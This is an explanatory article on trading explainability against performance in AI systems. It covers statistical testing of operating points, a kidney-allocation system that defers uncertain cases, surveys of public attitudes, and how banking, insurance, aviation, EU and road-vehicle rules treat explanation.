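| Tree, in order of testing | Trips with an error | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 leaves | 24 (1.2%) | 0.4% | Accepted |
| 32 leaves | 28 (1.4%) | 3% | Accepted |
| 16 leaves | 32 (1.6%) | 11% | Testing stops |
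| 8 leaves | not tested | | |

The company deploys the tree with 32 leaves. The 16-leaf tree also stayed under 2% in the test, but a tree whose true error rate is above the cap could do that well by chance more than one time in ten. If the 16-leaf tree had the same error rate over 20,000 trips, it would pass easily. More testing can therefore let a company deploy a more explainable system without raising its tolerance of risk.

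Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested Pareto Testing on speeding up a language model that classifies text, not on explainability. They capped the loss of accuracy and minimised computation. Methods that simply picked a setting that met the cap on the available data exceeded the cap more often than the permitted 10%, while Pareto Testing stayed within the tolerance. The method can minimise the number of leaves instead of computation because it needs only a score to minimise.

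The guarantee assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases the system will meet. Trips in June may not represent trips in December, and overseers who are alert during a two-week trial may not be after a year. Successive moments of one trip aren't independent, so the company has to count trips rather than individual actions. It must also keep the two sets of cases separate and use a valid p-value.

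The method bounds averages, so a robot could meet the cap overall and still fail often near one school, unless the company sets a separate cap for that area. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues did something similar when they capped the loss of accuracy for the worst-affected category of text. A company can also cap the rate of severe accidents, but it will need far more trips for a setting to pass. If no setting passes, the method returns nothing.

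### Choosing case by case

A company can use different operating points for different cases. It can use readable rules where they are reliable and send the remaining cases to a person or a stronger model.

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, apply this to kidneys from deceased donors in the United States, where nearly 30% of recovered kidneys are never transplanted. The organisations that place kidneys offer each one to compatible patients in order of priority. The kidney deteriorates during this process, so an organisation may depart from the order to place it faster, but it then passes over patients with higher priority.

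The system, called the Arbitrator, recommends whether to keep to the order. It doesn't choose the recipient. Its models estimate the probability *p* that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 places on the list. Keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the order costs 1, and taking an easily placed one out of it costs β. The expected costs are

keeping to the order: 1 − *p*

leaving the order: β × *p*

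Keeping to the order is therefore better when *p* is above 1 / (1 + β). Pollack and colleagues set β at 0.5 for their main results, which gives a threshold of two-thirds, so a kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance should leave the order. If β were 1, the threshold would be one-half and the same kidney should stay in it.

Two interpretable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules from a random forest, each estimate *p* with a 99% confidence interval. A model recommends an action only if its whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. If the interval is 50% to 66%, for example, the model recommends leaving the order. If it is 49% to 71%, the model abstains. The Arbitrator acts when both models recommend the same action, or when one recommends an action and the other abstains. It defers when both abstain or when they recommend different actions.

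Pollack and colleagues tested it on past records of 21,574 kidneys. They had no human reviewers, so they used XGBoost, the black box, to decide the deferred cases. They also tried a stricter version that acts only when both models give the same answer.

| Method | Decided by readable rules | Average cost | Increase over the black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost for every kidney | 0% | 0.131 | |
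| Rules when both models agree | 79.4% | 0.135 | 3.1% |
| Rules when either model is confident and the other doesn't disagree | 93.5% | 0.143 | 9.1% |

The last 14 percentage points of coverage, from 79.4% to about 93%, account for about two-thirds of the extra risk. A transplant service that tolerates little extra risk could stop at 79.4% and have people review the other fifth of the kidneys. That would triple the number of reviews, and a slow review also endangers the kidney.

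Kidney counts make an increase in average cost easier to picture. The test records include 2,738 kidneys that nobody transplanted, although a standard quality index put them in the better range. XGBoost would have flagged 2,079 of these for faster placement and the Arbitrator 1,920, or 159 fewer. Nobody knows how many of those 159 would have helped a patient.

Clinicians can, however, check the Arbitrator's 113 rules before anyone uses them. Pollack and colleagues had a language model compare the rules with published research. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. One of the eight takes some kidneys out of the order because the donor had a high creatinine level, a sign of kidney injury. The model cited recent studies suggesting that such an injury need not shorten the transplant's life. Physicians haven't verified this audit,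 so it shows only that the rules can be checked.

The 9.1% figure leaves out any benefit from correcting the rules, because each method is scored against what happened in the past. If transplant centres wrongly refused kidneys from donors with high creatinine, a model that predicts those refusals is counted as correct. The figure also depends on using XGBoost as a stand-in for the expert reviewers, who might do better or worse than XGBoost on the deferred cases, where it was right only 70% of the time.

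### Whose tolerance?

The company that picks the operating point often doesn't bear the risk. The delivery robot's customers benefit if it is punctual, but pedestrians risk being hit by it. Researchers have asked the public what they would choose, and the answers depend a good deal on the question.

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. When they didn't have to give up accuracy, people rated interpretability as more important for decisions with serious consequences and for those that allocate scarce resources, such as vaccines in short supply. In two further studies, people placed a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not explainable and one that was completely explainable but not accurate. On average they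 favoured accuracy, and more strongly when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce.

People were most willing to give up explanations in the cases where they had said explanations mattered most. These answers are consistent, since high stakes can make both accuracy and explanations more important. The shift was extremely small in the larger study, of 1,344 people. Nussberger and colleagues add that they had defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive. The slider ended at an AI with no accuracy at all, so a designer can learn little from it about whether people would give up one or two points of accuracy.

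In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues studied two citizens' juries, in which ordinary people hear experts and debate a question before voting. The juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, had 18 members each and sat for five days. Jurors chose between three imaginary systems, according to *Project explAIn* (2019), an interim report from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator. The table shows how all 36 voted.

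| Decision | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Offering offenders rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors thought a patient mainly needs to know that there is a matching kidney, and that the reason is secondary. But a rejected job applicant or an offender could use an explanation to do better next time. Jurors also doubted that there is always one best person for a job, which makes "accuracy" less meaningful in hiring, and they worried more about biased data outside medicine. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that rules on explanation should differ between fields. They note, however, that the choice of witnesses may have influenced the votes, because the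 medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses on jobs and crime were people who would use the systems.

The jurors would have had to give up 20 points of accuracy to get a full explanation. The ICO acknowledges that some experts consider such a trade-off artificial, and the measured loss for good interpretable models on tabular data is usually about a point or less. That 33 of 36 jurors chose the most accurate kidney system therefore doesn't show that they would reject the Arbitrator, which was 1.3 points less accurate than XGBoost. The jurors were also thinking mainly of explanations for patients, whereas the Arbitrator's rules are for the clinicians who have to check them.

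*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) contrasts the juries' results with those of a survey in which dermatology patients chose between systems that differed in several respects at once. Explainability had a weight of 26.6% in their preferences and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. These figures don't establish that patients would accept more wrong diagnoses in return for explanations, because a feature's weight in this type of survey depends partly on how widely the researchers vary it.

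Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, used a similar method to study why people want such safeguards. Each of 1,919 American job seekers made eight choices between two hiring systems with randomly assigned features. An explanation made a system 12.8 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Reducing wrongful rejections of qualified applicants from 30% to 10% made it 28.5 points more likely, and involving a human in the decision had about as large an effect.

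Wang and colleagues found that the right to appeal didn't matter more to applicants when the system made more errors, at least between 10% and 30%, and explanations followed the same pattern. If applicants valued these only for correcting errors, they should have valued them more at higher error rates. This is some evidence that people want an explanation partly as a matter of fair treatment, which supports requiring a minimum level of explanation even when the error rate is low. The evidence is limited because the applicants made their choices on a screen and never learned how well an appeal worked.

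None of these studies gives a value that a designer could use for β. In kidney allocation, β determines how the claims of patients near the top of the list are weighed against those of patients who might receive a kidney that would otherwise go to waste. Pollack and colleagues chose 0.5 themselves, tried values from 0.1 to 9, and left the question of how to elicit β for later work. Clinicians could propose a value, but patients on the waiting list stand to gain or lose from it, so a five-day jury, like the one on explanations, could also consider it.

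## How do regulators treat the trade-off?

Patients on a waiting list and pedestrians near a delivery robot don't choose the balance between explainability and performance in the system that affects them. A regulator can limit that choice on their behalf by requiring a minimum level of explainability, capping the harm, or both. It can also decide whether a system that performs unusually well may fall below the minimum. The rules in finance, aviation, European law and road transport differ on these questions, but none of them includes a score for explainability.

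| Rules | What they mainly ask for | Can better performance excuse a weaker explanation? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Documented and validated models | A 2025 proposal would allow it within limits | National guidance applies; the proposal doesn't |
| Insurance | Explanations of outcomes that matter to customers or solvency | Other safeguards can, for very complex systems | International guidance of 2025 |
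| EU aviation | Explanations for each audience, with safety evidence | Not directly | Drafts |
| EU AI Act | Information that lets people interpret and oversee a high-risk system | No | Main duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU data protection | A usable explanation of an automated decision | No | In force |
| Road vehicles (UN and UK) | Safety evidence and recorded data | The rules barely ask for explanations | Partly in force |

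### Banks and the case for a waiver

Supervisors expect banks to practise model risk management, which means checking that a faulty model can't cost the bank or its customers money unnoticed. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed six guidelines on this from five countries in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors. Only a couple mention explainability by name. The others imply it by requiring banks to document a model's logic, have independent staff check that the model is sound, and make sure that the board understands the model well enough to challenge it.

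When this review appeared in September 2025, the main American guidance was still an April 2011 text from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Under that guidance, people who use a model should be able to question its assumptions when its outputs don't seem to make sense. A 2021 OCC handbook adds that if a model is hard to evaluate, the bank should determine whether it is explainable enough for its use. Canada's supervisor, OSFI, had drafted a guideline under which validators should ensure that the relevant people can understand a model. OSFI published the final version in September 2025, effective May 2027.

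These guidelines demand the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. A bank rates each model by risk, complexity raises the rating, and a higher rating brings stricter checks. Models bought from other companies are even harder to explain. In a British survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The American guidance lets a bank compensate by testing how such a model responds to different inputs and comparing it with other models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter, and treats a bought model as unfit for use if the bank using it doesn't fully understand it.

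Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think regulators should openly recognise that explainability and performance can conflict. Their proposals, which are their own views and not those of the institute's parent, the Bank for International Settlements, would work roughly as follows:

1. The bank rates each use of AI by risk. Decisions that it must explain to customers or supervisors, or that could cause large losses, get a higher standard of explainability.
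2. If its developers want a complex model, they justify it against simpler ones by showing how much better it performs, including in scenarios with very different inputs.
3. If the complex model still falls short of the standard, the supervisor can grant a waiver. The shortfall has to be limited, and the model has to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones.
4. The waiver comes with safeguards, such as frequent tests of stability, continuous monitoring, human oversight, and circuit breakers that halt the model automatically in extreme conditions. For the most consequential uses, the bank must also be ready to stop using the model quickly.

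The second step is a sensible default because it puts the burden of proof on the developers who want the black box. It also calls for the measurement that DARPA's chart lacked, made on the bank's own data. But the waiver in the third step might rarely apply. Good interpretable models predict about as well as black boxes on tabular data such as credit records, so few black-box credit models are likely to be significantly better. A language model may well outperform anything simpler at reading contracts, but its shortfall in explainability is too large to count as limited. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves expect that opacity may confine language models to low-risk work.

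Supervisors would also have trouble deciding what counts as a limited shortfall. The paper describes explainability as a matter of degree, with a threshold that depends on the context and on who is assessing the model, and notes that no metric for the correctness or completeness of explanations is universally accepted. Supervisors applying the waiver would therefore have to weigh a measured gain in performance against a judgement about explainability. Two supervisors could reach different decisions about the same model, and the bank would have no accepted score to cite in response.

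### A price on opacity

Models that determine how much capital a bank must hold are a harder case, because the bank saves money whenever its model underestimates risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest letting banks use complex models only for some types of loan, or applying a stricter output floor. An output floor prevents a bank's own model from reducing its capital requirement below a set percentage of the figure given by the regulator's standard method. Under the international Basel III rules, that percentage will be 72.5% once the floor is fully phased in.

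Suppose a bank has £100 million of risk-weighted assets (loans adjusted for risk) under the standard method and £60 million under its opaque model. The regulator sets a floor of 85% for opaque models, and the bank must hold capital worth 8% of its risk-weighted assets. All these figures except the ordinary floor are invented.

| Basis | Risk-weighted assets | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque model without a floor | £60 million | £4.8 million |
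| Ordinary floor of 72.5% | £72.5 million | £5.8 million |
| Stricter floor of 85% | £85 million | £6.8 million |

An explainable model that also estimated £60 million would be subject to the ordinary floor, so this bank must hold an extra £1 million of capital because its model is opaque. Even an explainable model that estimated £80 million would require less capital than the opaque one. The floor therefore acts as a penalty on opacity, like the penalty on each leaf of a decision tree, but the regulator only has to sort models into two groups, not measure explainability on a scale. The floor also limits the damage if the opaque model is wrong. But a bank gains nothing from improving an opaque model whose estimate is already below the floor.

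### What insurers may use instead of an explanation

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors issued guidance on AI in July 2025. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, supervisors should require insurers to explain outcomes meaningfully, especially outcomes that materially affect customers or the insurer's solvency. An insurer can use only simple systems, or use a complex one only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional model. It can also deploy a complex system with explanation tools such as SHAP, provided it recognises the tools' limits. If the risk is high or the tools are inadequate, it could consider a simpler model.

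If an insurer can't achieve the desired explainability with a very complex system, the guidance suggests other measures, such as human oversight and tighter control of data. It acknowledges a trade-off more readily than most of the banking guidelines do. But human oversight is a doubtful substitute for an explanation, because without one the overseer may have no way to check the system.

The guidance also gives the example of an insurer telling a driver that her premium depended 40% on her driving history, 30% on her type of vehicle and 20% on where she lives. As with other attributions, she couldn't tell from these percentages whether a different car would lower her premium.

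### Compliance as a third goal

Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) argue in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* that a choice between accuracy and explainability leaves out a bank's need to satisfy its regulator as well as its customers. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance, including developers, managers and consultants. Each ranked five considerations: accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. The researchers used the rankings to prompt discussion and ran no statistics on them. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

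Interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system must meet before anyone considers its other qualities. Some ranked compliance low because they took it for granted. Ease of understanding then determined whether people used the system. One developer showed SHAP plots to a business team used to regression coefficients. The team couldn't follow them, so he had to sort the inputs by hand into those with a linear, inverse or complex effect. Cost and speed mattered mostly as limits on what was practical. For example, customer-service staff would ignore a tool that took an hour to answer.

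The people Evite and colleagues interviewed thought a system needed accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding. The researchers call this a "trilemma", but the word doesn't fit well because a trilemma forces people to give up one of three things. The interviewees describe something closer to the threshold method, with minimum levels for accuracy and compliance. Compliance also isn't fully separate from explainability, because the rules require an explanation, among other things. A bank may therefore need two explanations, one that satisfies its auditors and one that its staff can use.

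The interviews also show that people's beliefs about the rules can differ from the rules. Two interviewees from the same bank reported that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority don't allow black boxes such as neural networks in decision-making. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, which has used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk. They also cite a 2023 report in which the European Banking Authority asks banks to balance performance against explainability and avoid unnecessary complexity. The two accounts don't strictly conflict, because machine learning includes readable models. Still, a bank may rule out opaque models because it expects a long argument with its supervisor, even where no rule forbids them.

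Banks have used opaque models more freely where supervisors ask fewer questions. The developer with the SHAP plots had worked on a credit-scoring project in Asia that used unusual data, such as how often customers logged in to an app. He said the project increased the bank's number of credit-card customers by 40% while keeping risk within the bank's limits. A European bank that avoids such models may be missing similar gains, though one developer's account isn't enough to show how much of the growth required an opaque model.

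### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority people hand over to it. The table lists the levels, with invented examples of an aircraft taxiing to a runway. EASA added Level 0 later.

| Level | Who decides and acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI processes information without contact with the user or any link to a decision | It sorts sensor recordings in the background |
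| 1A | The pilot decides and acts, and the AI adds to what she can perceive | It marks a vehicle on her display |
| 1B | The pilot decides and acts, and the AI helps her choose | It advises her to brake |
| 2A | The AI can act to help with her task, and she can override it | It follows the route she has chosen |
| 2B | She and the AI share a goal, and she can override it | They find a new route when a taxiway closes |
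| 3A | The AI decides and acts, and a person safeguards it | It taxis while someone monitors it remotely |
| 3B | The AI decides and acts without supervision | Nobody monitors it |

In its March 2024 guidance, EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. It distinguishes two kinds. Operational explainability is for people using the system in flight or in air traffic control, who need to anticipate what the AI will do and understand what it has just done. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certifiers, maintenance staff and accident investigators, who need far more detail to find errors, biases and the limits of the model.

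When an aircraft brakes on a taxiway, the pilot might need only the explanation "vehicle ahead", within a second. An investigator might spend a month finding out why the network detected a vehicle that wasn't there. EASA requires recorded data for such investigations and for the operator's continuous safety monitoring. This difference between what pilots and investigators need is consistent with the apartment-price experiments, in which the same formula helped the researchers but distracted the people making decisions.

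Every application needs a full analysis of its safety, security and ethics. The depth of the other requirements, including those on explainability, depends on the level of AI and the harm that a failure could cause. As the AI's authority grows from Level 1 to Level 2, the pilot needs more operational explanations, because she has to judge whether to override an action that the system is already carrying out. At Level 3B there is nobody in the operation to read an explanation, so only engineers, certifiers and investigators still need one.

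EASA accepts that a machine-learning system may be too opaque to meet all of the agency's objectives, in which case the remaining risk has to be dealt with by other means. Unlike the waiver proposed for banks, this allowance doesn't depend on how well the system performs. For now, EASA also keeps machine learning out of the most critical functions. Aviation engineers grade components from A, whose failure could be catastrophic, down through B, C and D. EASA's 2024 guidance excludes grades A and B for models trained on labelled examples, and allows only grade D for models trained on unlabelled data. Its reasons are limited experience and a lack of agreed ways to show compliance, so opacity is only part of the explanation for these limits.

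On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI to address the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal is not yet binding and covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would connect this general framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that it adjusts assurance requirements for the effect on safety as well as for the system's authority.

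On 3 June 2026, EASA published a draft of new guidance, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, including operations where the user is remote or absent. Adding reinforcement learning matters particularly for autonomous systems, because most learned control policies come from it and the 2024 guidance had left it for later.

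The draft may also let EASA require less assurance for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer. A personal blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes a "net safety benefit" that could lower such a system's required assurance level by one step, except for the most catastrophic failures. An EASA board would judge each case. If the description is right, this is the closest that aviation comes to the banking waiver, although it relaxes the rigour of assurance as a whole and not explainability in particular. The same post describes an independent "operational oversight system" that could stand in for a human supervisor when nobody is watching.

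In a paper for an aviation conference in September, EASA (2026) writes that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. It suggests that AI tools that approved organisations use in their work may not need separate qualification if someone fully and independently verifies the output. This suggestion, like the maze results, depends on whether people can check the answer.

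### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest rules to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that score people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Under Article 13, a provider must make such a system transparent enough for the organisation that deploys it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, describe what the system can do to help explain its output.

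Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, or overreliance. Complying with Article 13 could therefore make it harder to comply with Article 14. If a bank added an explanation to each credit score to satisfy Article 13, its staff might accept more wrong scores, as people did with the law questions. The provider would need to test the explanation on the people who will use it, which Article 13 doesn't expressly require.

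Article 86 gives people the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of some decisions that affect them. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system on the Act's main list of high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful. The organisation has to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't cover critical infrastructure such as power supply, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

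None of these articles exempts a very accurate black box. But some of the Act's wording is flexible, such as "sufficiently" transparent and "appropriate and proportionate" measures, so a provider can argue that a modest explanation is enough for a modest risk. Article 9 comes closest to addressing a trade-off. It directs providers to consider how the Act's requirements affect one another and to achieve an "appropriate balance" in carrying them out. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and has the Commission encourage benchmarks for it. It has no equivalent provision for explainability, so a provider will have to weigh a numerical measure of accuracy against a written description of explainability.

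These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. An amending law that came into force on 27 July delayed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 13 and 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 86 depends on the same list, but its starting date is less clear because it belongs to a separate chapter on remedies.

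Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act don't apply directly to aircraft and cars. The EU has to take those requirements into account when it writes the rules for each sector, which is why EASA is translating them into aviation specifications.

### What an explanation must contain

Data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice set out what that right includes. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she asked how the assessment worked. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions.

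The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent different data about them would have led to a different result.

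The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. A plausible reason that the model didn't use would fail, even if it satisfied the customer. The explanation must also be intelligible, which rules out a faithful account that nobody can follow. A company can't make up for failing one requirement by doing well on the other.

The suggestion about different data is useful because it doesn't require an interpretable model. For example, if a lender's neural network refuses an applicant who earns £30,000, the lender can run it again with other incomes and might find that it would have approved her at £34,000. That answer is true of the network even though nobody can interpret its weights, and providing it doesn't reduce the network's accuracy. Unlike an attribution, it also shows her whether earning more would help. It may still mislead her if a rise in income usually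 comes with other changes, such as a new job, that make the network less likely to approve her. If several different changes would each reverse the decision, the lender can choose which one to mention.

The Court considered a conflict between explanation and trade secrets, but not one between explanation and accuracy. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A company can't defend an unexplained decision by showing that its model is right more often than an explainable one.

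The right covers decisions that are essentially automated, whereas Article 86 of the AI Act can also apply when an official makes the final decision based on a system's output. Together they will cover many more decisions than either does alone. Most decisions by robots and vehicles, such as a car's decision to brake, fall outside both because they aren't responses to a person's application.

### Cars on public roads

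Rules for self-driving vehicles mainly require proof of safety and recorded data. The first international rule, UN Regulation No. 157, has been in force since January 2021 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The car must show the driver whether the system is active. It must also record when the system switched on or off, when it prompted the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. These records show whether the driver or the system was driving, but they don't contain the reasons for the car's actions.

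The UN's forum for vehicle regulations has since drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems and scheduled its adoption for June 2026. UN regulations normally enter into force at least six months after adoption, so on this timetable no manufacturer could get approval under it before about the start of 2027. The draft requires a manufacturer to have an audited safety management system and to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The vehicle must then pass tests on tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer must monitor it in service and report problems.

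Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a similar approach. A vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government must set safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The company behind the vehicle must supply safety information, and it commits an offence if it gives false information or withholds required information. Inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. The government has said it will bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

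Neither set of rules requires a car to explain a manoeuvre to its passengers. Some driving models do write down their reasons, but cars that use them must pass the same safety tests as any other car. This avoids rewarding text that passengers can't read in time and that may have no effect on the driving.

Explainability still matters to the manufacturer because it can make a safety case easier to argue. A proof about a readable lane-changing rule, like the one about the small decision tree for Pong, might replace millions of kilometres of testing, as long as the cameras give the rule correct information. The manufacturer would then choose the readable rule because getting it approved would cost less.

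Suppose a self-driving car in Britain brakes sharply for a shadow and a cyclist runs into the back of it. The recorder shows that the car was driving itself. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the cyclist can claim from the car's insurer if the car caused the accident, although her own carelessness could reduce the payment. She doesn't have to show why the software mistook a shadow for an obstacle. The manufacturer's engineers still need to find out why, so that they can prevent the same error in other cars with that software.
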